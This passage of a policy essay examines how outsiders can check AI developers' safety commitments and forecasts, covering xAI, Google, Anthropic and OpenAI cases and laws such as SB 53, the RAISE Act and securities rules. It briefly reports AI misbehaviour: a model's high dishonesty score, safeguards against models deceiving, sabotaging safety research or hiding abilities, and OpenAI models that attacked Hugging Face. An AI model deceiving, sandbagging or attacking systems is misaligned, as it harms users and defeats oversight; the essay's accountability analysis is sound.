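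In the same card, xAI explained why it had gone ahead, and the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes its reasons. The model was meant for coding, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results did "not currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding agents, which act with less supervision. Even if xAI was right about the risk, it excused itself from its own rule by forecasting how people would use the model. The rule had no such exception, and xAI could have changed it before the release.

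xAI clearly breached its safety policy with its coding model. Drew reached the same conclusion from the company's documents in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

Outsiders could check the rule easily because xAI published the test result in its model card. Otherwise, someone would have had to run the test on the released model. Most developers of AI agents publish less. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of them and no data from third-party testing for 23.

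Outsiders can notice a missing safety report as easily as a bad result, but a missing report isn't always a breach. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) drew attention to one such case in July 2025. AI Lab Watch described the model card that xAI published in August as the company's first. The Seoul signatories had agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but set no deadline for doing so after each release. A critic could fairly say that xAI ignored the purpose of the commitment, but it is harder to say when the company broke it.

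### Google's two answers about Deep Think

Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, on 12 February 2026. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project found no new evaluations, so it asked whether Google had published any.

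A Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. When The Midas Project followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model, and that people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

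The first answer was a poor defence, even if accurate, because the commitment depends on how much better the system performs, and an old model with a better reasoning mode can still perform much better. Some of the gap between the two scores probably comes from comparing a special reasoning mode with an ordinary model, but a rise of more than 50 percentage points at least needs an explanation.

The second answer is stronger. As Gallagher quotes it, the commitment is to run evaluations, not to publish them before launch. Google kept the commitment if it ran the additional tests before launch and they covered the new capabilities, even though it left the public without the results for a week. Otherwise, it broke the commitment. The verdict is "cannot tell", and Google could settle this by publishing the dates and scope of the tests.

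### A breach that only Anthropic could see

The search step would not have helped with the tests that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024. No public document was due on the deadline, and users would have noticed no difference in the model. The breach became public only because Anthropic recorded the delay in its own log.

Comparing developers by their number of known breaches can mislead. Anthropic's three-day delay was far less serious than xAI's release of a model well above its own limit, yet each would count as one breach. A company that keeps no public log might appear to have a perfect record. A better comparison would note how each breach came to light and give a developer some credit for reporting one that nobody else could have found.

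A company should get only limited credit for disclosing its own failures, because it chooses which ones to disclose. It may admit to small procedural failures and keep quiet about worse ones. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but readers can't rule it out from the company's log.

Insiders are the other main source of evidence about internal matters, as in the Superalignment case. But they can take months to come forward.

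### What scores for whole companies measure

Several groups have tried to check many commitments at once. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which meant 480 judgements across the 16 companies.

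Two researchers independently made each of the 480 judgements about whether the evidence was enough, using only the companies' own disclosures up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording was one of the main reasons that even people who had studied the commitments closely disagreed.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The results varied even more by type of commitment. Companies averaged 92% on provenance, which means marking or tracing AI-made audio and images, but only 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give this figure as 22.9%, but the company scores they report fit 17%.)

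Individual indicators show the differences more clearly:

| What a company had to show | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports its models' capabilities | 16 |
| It reports inappropriate uses | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its red-teaming covers all the listed risks | 2 |
| It empowers its trust and safety teams | 2 |
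| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It supports initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence that the company had done what it said. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so most of the zeros are better read as unknown than as broken commitments.

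The high scores also need careful interpretation. Fourteen companies got full scores for provenance, but many of them made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark as AI-generated. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

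The study is better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that companies making public commitments should also publish how they meet them. The scores are nearly two years old, so they are a poor guide to any company's current practice.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for its July 2026 index. The evidence was mostly public, but the institute also surveyed the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that five completed the survey and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

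These grades measure the overall quality of a company's safety practices, so a company that kept every commitment could still get a bad grade because it had committed to very little. The reviewers could weight the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

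According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. This is the most useful finding about commitments, and it doesn't depend on the grades. Anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. Readers may disagree about whether a particular change weakens a pledge, but they can judge that without inside information.

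Weakening a commitment is different from breaking it. A company that publishes a weaker policy and then follows it has kept to its current text, although people who relied on the old one have good reason to complain. Companies may also have made the same commitment elsewhere. All four signed the Seoul commitments, agreeing "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They can't cancel that promise by editing their own policies.

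Anthropic probably did not break the Seoul promise just by dropping its general duty to pause in February 2026. The Seoul text lets companies change their approaches if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic explained its reasons. It would break the promise if it went on to deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below the level it considered intolerable. A reader looking for such a breach could start with Anthropic's Risk Reports, especially any that justified going ahead by citing the risks from other companies' models.

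### Anthropic's delay in pretraining

Two more recent statements by Anthropic are much harder to check. Both come from the essay that Amodei published on 30 November 2026, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered the same day. In one, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

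*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says Anthropic put off pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

Checking this starts with deciding how far it is a commitment. Amodei was partly reporting a decision Anthropic had already made. But he also presented the company's actions as showing its belief in slowing AI development, and several weeks of the delay were still to come. A reasonable reader would take him to mean that Anthropic would not start before January, and would feel misled if it did.

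The earliest permissible date depends on when in November Anthropic had planned to start. If it had planned to start by 20 November, six weeks would be over by 1 January, which would be the earliest permissible date because Anthropic promised a start in January. If it had planned to start on 30 November, the earliest date would be 11 January. A December start would be a breach in either case, but a start in the first ten days of January would be a breach only if it came less than six weeks after the planned date.

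The start of a training run leaves almost no public trace, because it happens on computers that outsiders can't inspect. If Anthropic released the new model surprisingly early in 2027, people might suspect that training had started too soon, but the company could also have trained the model faster than they expected. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that it had planned to start in November. If the model would not have been ready for training until January anyway, the company would have given up nothing, though there is no evidence that this was the case.

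A reader could ask Anthropic for the planned and actual start dates, and ask it to state clearly which training run counts as the next model's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. One of them could check the internal schedule and confirm both dates without revealing anything sensitive about the model.

As of 5 December, the delay has not ended, so nobody can yet record the commitment as kept. If neither Anthropic nor an evaluator has confirmed the dates by the end of January, the verdict will be "cannot tell".

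### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other new commitment is not to use each model that advances the frontier of capabilities for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after training it (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

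The sentence names an actor, an act and a period, but each part leaves room for argument:

- Training has several stages, and a company may keep adjusting a model until its release, so the day on which the 14 days begin is unclear.
- Anthropic would presumably decide for itself whether a model advances the frontier.
- Safety research often improves capabilities too, and a tool that a model builds for one team may soon be useful to another.

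Anthropic is adopting the wait "as an experiment", so it is free to end the experiment. Until it does, using a new model early would still be a breach. The company should announce the end of the experiment before it uses a model in a way the wait would have ruled out, because otherwise it could claim afterwards that the experiment was already over.

This commitment is quite specific by the standards of most safety plans, but it is among the hardest discussed here for an outsider to check. A breach would show up in Anthropic's internal records of who used the model and for what, but not in anything the public can see. An outsider who asked the company would get at most an assurance. An embedded evaluator who could search those records might find a breach, but would need to know what Anthropic counts as capabilities research.

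### How much the two pledges would achieve

A developer can keep a commitment without making much difference. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's model suggests that the six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland and his colleagues think this is a slight underestimate. If it is roughly right, each week of delay postpones those capabilities by less than half a day, largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

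They expect the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, provided that Anthropic maintains it throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Their median estimates are that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They think waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not independent support for Lifland's. If that model is wrong about how AI progress speeds up further progress, both estimates will be wrong.

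Häggström is much harsher and calls the 14-day promise "lame". He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself quickly. The six waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei considers even six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland and Anthropic are partly talking about different things. Lifland's figure of two to three days measures how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, whereas Anthropic's main reason for delaying pretraining was to improve security and alignment first. If six weeks of work made the new model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it hardly changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. But outsiders would need evidence of that improvement, which the length of the delay doesn't provide. It makes sense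 to record separately whether Anthropic kept to the delay and what it gained.

### Public events and internal matters

The Superalignment case suggested that commitments might be harder to check than forecasts. The other cases point to a different explanation, which is that the subject of a statement matters more than whether it is a forecast or a commitment. The table gives an example of each combination:

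| | Public events | Internal matters |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | OpenAI was optimistic that it could solve alignment by July 2027, with evidence that would convince other researchers. Outsiders can see whether those researchers are convinced. | OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. Outsiders need OpenAI's own figures. |
| Commitment | The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Outsiders can look for the documents. | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research. Outsiders need Anthropic's records, a leak or an evaluator's report. |

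The evidence an outsider needs depends mostly on the column and only slightly on the row. The White House study fits this pattern. All its indicators came from commitments, yet the number of companies with enough public evidence ranged from all 16 for reporting capabilities to one for detecting insider threats.

That study is weaker support than it looks, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so internal matters were bound to score badly. The study also contains an exception, since no company earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI, even though such support would be easy to see. Either the companies did little of this work or the criterion was too demanding.

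To check a commitment, outsiders need the developer to release the particular fact that would settle whether it was kept. A dishonesty score is an internal test result, but xAI published its score, so outsiders could judge the breach in minutes. Google made the new version of Deep Think available to the public, but nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had tested it in time. Even releasing the relevant fact isn't enough when the commitment's wording is in dispute, as it was with GPT-5.3-Codex.

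Whether a statement is a forecast or a commitment still affects how easily outsiders can check it, especially when it concerns internal matters. A developer has a reason to announce that an internal forecast came true, as OpenAI did when it said it had built its research intern. It has less reason to announce that it kept a routine commitment, and a strong reason not to mention that it broke one. A commitment to refrain from something is even harder to check, because the developer could break it on any day it applies and a single check can't cover every day.

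So the claim is roughly right. Someone with limited time should start with statements about public events, whether they are forecasts or commitments, and ask the developer to publish more about the rest. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done within about six months of making a commitment. For the 14-day wait, Anthropic could publish the dates when each new frontier model finished training and when the company first used it for capabilities research. An embedded evaluator could confirm the dates, and anyone could then check whether the company had waited 14 days.

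## What the law asks of forecasts and commitments

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer kept a commitment, because the evidence is inside the company. A regulator or a court can order the company to produce that evidence, so it matters which statements in a safety plan have legal force. California can now punish a large developer for breaking its published framework. Courts usually treat forecasts more leniently, because they tend to ask whether the speaker had good grounds at the time, not whether the forecast came true.

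### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

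The words "comply with" matter most. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

SB 53 lists subjects that a company's framework has to address, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models, but it doesn't set a standard of safety. The company decides what to commit to on each subject. If it writes only that it "strives to learn" from monitoring its models, the attorney general will have nothing to enforce.

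SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that developers must review their frameworks every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. A developer could therefore drop a duty to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply by publishing the new framework and its reasons for the change.

The commitments a company must keep under the Act also depend on which document is its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance document separate from their main safety policies. If that document is the framework, the duty to comply doesn't cover a commitment that appears only in a voluntary policy or a chief executive's essay. For that reason, the duty probably doesn't cover Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research.

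Under SB 53, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement anywhere about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes an exception for statements made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Lawmakers added the exception while the bill was moving through the California Legislature, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

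Suppose a developer forecasts in October that its monitoring system will be ready by January, and the system isn't ready until June. Missing the date doesn't by itself make the forecast a false statement under the Act. But the Act's exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so it wouldn't protect the developer if its engineers had told it in September that they needed another year. It also might not protect an executive who sincerely believed in the January date but never asked the engineers.

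The exception covers only statements. A developer that breaks a commitment in its framework because it honestly misread the text has still failed to comply, although the penalty might be lower.

Even the maximum penalty is small for these companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The bad publicity from a lawsuit, and the internal documents it brought to light, would hurt a company more than the penalty.

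### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

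New York's law requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements in the disclosures and documents that the law requires. If that description is right, the ban is narrower than California's, because it would not cover a careless claim in an interview. But New York's attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. For a company with billions in revenue, an order to publish a missing document could matter more than a fine.

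New York also gives developers less time to report safety incidents, generally 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. Alston & Bird, another law firm, says a developer in New York must report when it reasonably believes an incident has happened, even if it isn't certain. These rules don't directly concern forecasts, but officials can learn from incident reports that a safeguard failed after the developer had said it would work.

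New York's RAISE Act may become more demanding, because a new state office will have the power to write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

### A forecast for European regulators

The European Union asks developers for a forecast in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 1.1 of its Safety and Security chapter, each company defines tiers of systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). It then estimates when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

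The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A signatory that gives no estimate has broken a commitment. If a signatory estimates late 2027 and reaches the tier in March, its forecast was wrong, but it hasn't broken the code as long as its justification was sound.

A taskforce of signatory companies discussed these forecasts at its third meeting, in March 2026. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* called the estimate a proposal, but the code had contained it from the start. The discussion was mainly about methods. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reported that participants considered combining companies' estimates into a single view of the industry, and the European Commission was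 considering using the combined forecasts.

A combined forecast would probably be more accurate than most individual ones, since some errors would cancel out. Companies might also be more candid if nobody could trace a figure to them. But outsiders could score only the industry's forecast, not the forecast of the developer whose safety plan they were reading.

The public may not see the individual estimates. Companies give their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but under the code they only have to publish a summary, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The measure covers when a more dangerous model will arrive and what safeguards it would require, but not when those safeguards will be ready. Without that date, even the AI Office can't work out how likely a safeguard is to be late.

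### The allegation against OpenAI

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), these safeguards are supposed to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, but said that The Midas Project had misinterpreted it and that the company was complying with the law.

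As a second defence, OpenAI could argue that the stricter requirements never applied. In its safety report on the model, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" level in cybersecurity and was treating it as High as a precaution. But it also wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with that level, which makes it hard to argue that the model needed none of them. The dispute is therefore about which safeguards the High level required.

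A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant, and no court is known to have ruled on how to read a framework under SB 53. A framework isn't a contract, but courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and OpenAI drafted its framework. If courts accepted the developer's interpretation whenever the text was unclear, companies would have a reason to write unclear frameworks.

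The claim that OpenAI failed to follow its framework is stronger than any claim that it misled people about whether it had. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation when it released the model, which is good evidence that it acted in good faith, but that doesn't excuse a failure to comply.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling or penalty, so the allegation remains unproven.

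In July, critics raised a similar question about the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that an internally deployed model appeared to have met the framework's "Critical" standard for cybersecurity. The founder of The Midas Project agreed that this was the plain reading of the framework. If they were right, OpenAI had to specify adequate safeguards before developing that model further. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a different model, Astra, but this didn't settle whether the internally deployed model had met the standard.

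### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported the investigation on 30 September, shortly after several AI security incidents became public. Two weeks later, Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, according to a summary of her report, Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

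A subpoena is a request for evidence, not an accusation, and the FTC may end the inquiries without taking action. It hasn't published a theory of what either company did wrong. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which it defines as those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It has often treated a broken promise as deception. In 2000, for example, it sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop that had told customers it would never share their personal information and then offered its customer list for sale.

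For other claims, the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis before making them. An AI company that told customers its next safeguard would stop nearly all attacks would need some evidence, such as test results. It would be in a much better legal position if it had said only that it hoped the safeguard would do this.

These rules suit statements that help sell a product, but much of a safety plan has little to do with whether people buy a chatbot subscription. A forecast about when AI will automate research could be very important to the public without being material to consumers.

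### Forecasts made to investors

US securities law has more detailed rules on forecasts, because companies regularly make them to investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. A company generally can't lose a private lawsuit over such a statement if it labelled the statement forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading.

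The safe harbor applies to forecasts and intentions alike. It covers financial projections and management's "plans and objectives" for future operations. An investor who sued over "we expect to finish the safeguard by January" would face the same obstacle if the company had written "we plan to" instead.

The warnings have to be specific. Courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that might happen when it knows it has already happened. A developer couldn't safely warn that attackers "may" get past its filters if it knew they were doing so every week.

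The safe harbor doesn't protect companies from the government, and it doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Congress excluded IPO statements because investors know much less about a company that is new to the market. Anthropic is preparing an IPO, so it can't rely on the safe harbor for the forecasts in its prospectus, although courts may still take clear warnings into account.

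In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over payments from drug makers. The Court also held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Justice Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer.

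A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" in a prospectus would not be liable merely because the safeguards later failed. It might be liable if it had never tested them, or if its own testers had told it the safeguards were inadequate, because a reasonable investor would assume the belief rested on a serious check.

Omnicare's opinion was about the present, but courts have used the same approach for forecasts. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), investors sued a drug company that had been optimistic about getting a multiple sclerosis drug approved by a certain date. Regulators had privately criticised the design of its trials, and approval came after that date. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Sanofi, reasoning that a company doesn't have to reveal every fact that undermines its optimism, and that experienced investors know regulators and drug makers argue about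 trials. Readers of a safety plan may have less experience, so a similar omission could mislead them more.

### When a forecast goes out of date

American courts disagree about whether a company must tell investors when later events make a once-reasonable forecast unrealistic. They call this disputed obligation a duty to update, and distinguish it from the duty to correct, which applies to a statement that was already false when the company made it.

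The federal appeals court in Chicago drew this distinction in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company* (1995), a case about what a diesel engine maker had told investors about its warranty costs. If a company makes a statement about the past or present that it believes is true, and later learns that the statement was wrong when made, it has to correct it within a reasonable time. But the court rejected a duty to update a forecast because of later events. In its view, a forecast can be fraudulent only if it was unreasonable or insincere when made.

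The federal appeals court in Philadelphia was a little more open to a duty to update. *In re Burlington Coat Factory Securities Litigation* (1997) concerned a clothing retailer whose chief accounting officer had said he was comfortable with analysts' estimates of its profits. In an opinion by the future Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito, the court held that an ordinary profit forecast doesn't carry an implied promise to update it, but left room for a duty in narrower cases.

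The same court decided such a case later that year, in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats*. Quaker, a food company, had published a guideline for how much debt it would carry. It then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, which would push its debt far above the guideline, and for a time said nothing to the public. The court allowed investors to sue because they could reasonably expect Quaker to tell them if it was abandoning a published policy.

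The Quaker case is the closest of these to a safety plan. Quaker's guideline was more like a public goal than a forecast, because managers chose the figure and controlled whether the company stayed within it. The court's reasoning would apply more strongly to an AI developer that had secretly given up on a safety goal with a deadline than to one whose forecast of AI progress had become less likely.

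Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which meant that some of its earlier risk ratings had been too low when it published them. That called for a correction, and Anthropic did publish higher ratings. OpenAI's expectation that it would update its framework before any model became Critical, by contrast, may well have been reasonable in April 2025. The Chicago court wouldn't have required OpenAI to announce in the summer of 2026 that the update was running late. The Philadelphia court might have, if it saw OpenAI's statement as a policy rather than a prediction. Whether OpenAI had a moral duty to tell the public is a separate question.

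The 1995 Act doesn't settle the disagreement, because it provides only that its safe harbor creates no duty to update. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether other securities law creates one.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The cover pages present the company's unusual structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

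Those people can't enforce the duty themselves, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over it. Once Anthropic is listed, shareholders will need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue.

The filing's language about danger is cautious. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted its reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the full sentence, quoted in Lansing (2026), *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Anthropic writes only that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose such risks if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. Reporting these concerns is neither a forecast nor a commitment. Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought it was playing down the danger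 to look like a normal company.

Anthropic tells investors that its views on safety could cost them money. It says it advocates industry-wide standards so that AI doesn't advance faster than the safety practices needed to support it. It says there is "no assurance" that policymakers will adopt such standards, but if they did, the standards could affect how and when it releases models and slow its growth. Another risk factor is that regulators could use its openness about safety as a reason to treat it more strictly than less transparent competitors.

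Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting in embedded evaluators. About a month later, Amodei announced the delay in pretraining. If Mowshowitz read the filing correctly, Anthropic did more for safety than it had led investors to expect. More likely, the filing described what Anthropic wanted the industry to do and left the company free to take smaller steps alone.

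The delay may have legal consequences for the filing because investors who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement when it took effect. Until then, Anthropic can amend it, and would have to if the delay made any important part misleading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) reported that an amendment of 2 November still gave no price range or trading date.

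Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Outsiders can compare this with what Anthropic has written in its safety plans about the risks of automated research. If a company told investors that automation was close and told the public that the resulting risk was distant, it would need to explain at least one of the forecasts.

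In a securities filing, an AI company must disclose what would matter to someone buying shares. This duty is narrower than the one Lansing expected, which was to tell the whole truth. A small chance of a disaster that killed many people but left the company solvent might get little space. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic's Risk Reports already serve part of this purpose, but members of the public can't sue over a misleading Risk Report the way investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

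### Reasonable grounds and verified plans

Australian consumer law addresses the problem that the evidence is inside the company. If a business makes a statement about a future matter without reasonable grounds, the law treats the statement as misleading. The court will assume the business had no such grounds unless it produces evidence that it did. Once the business produces that evidence, the other side still has to persuade the court that the statement was misleading.

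The rule covers both forecasts and commitments, because a "future matter" includes whether the speaker will do something. A developer that said "we will finish the monitoring system by January" would need grounds for believing it, such as a budget and a realistic schedule. The developer would not be liable under this rule just because it finished late.

Parties can dispute whether a statement is about the future. In a case that ended in 2020, Australia's consumer regulator sued the supermarket chain Woolworths for labelling disposable plates and cutlery "biodegradable and compostable". The regulator argued that the label was a prediction about what would happen to the products after use. The courts decided that it described what the products were already like, so the special rule for predictions didn't apply. An AI company could likewise argue that "our model is safe" describes the model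 as it is now, even though customers care about what it will do when they use it.

The European Union has stricter rules for environmental claims. Since 27 September 2026, a business that makes a claim about its future environmental performance, such as "climate neutral by 2035", must support it with clear, public and verifiable commitments. The commitments must be part of a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and the resources needed to meet them. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. A claim that doesn't meet these requirements can count as misleading even if it might still come true.

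The rule for green claims has no equivalent for claims about AI safety, but it is a useful comparison. Anthropic's Roadmap is public and has dates, and some of its goals are measurable. But it doesn't include the budget or staff for each goal, and Anthropic's outside reviewers check the company's procedures, not whether it met its goals. If the green claims rule applied to AI safety, Anthropic would have to add those resources to the Roadmap and have outside reviewers check whether it met its goals before using the Roadmap to advertise how safe its future models will be.

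### Who can go to court

These rules protect different people, and a member of the public can use few of them directly.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What a member of the public can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The public, against catastrophic risk | Complain to the state's attorney general, who decides whether to sue |
| EU Code of Practice | People in the EU, against systemic risk | Send evidence to the AI Office |
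| FTC Act | Consumers | Complain to the FTC, but not sue under the Act |
| US securities law | Investors | Sue only after buying or selling the company's securities, and only over the resulting loss |
| Australian consumer law | People and businesses misled by a company's commercial conduct | Ask a court for an injunction, or for damages after suffering a loss |
| EU rule on green claims | Consumers | Seek a remedy if harmed, or ask a consumer group or national authority to act, but only over environmental claims |

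The Australian rule is the most open to claimants because any person can ask for an injunction, even someone who has lost nothing. The claimant would still have to show that the developer did business in Australia and that publishing its safety plan was part of its commercial activity. The second point would be easier to prove if the developer used the plan to win customers.

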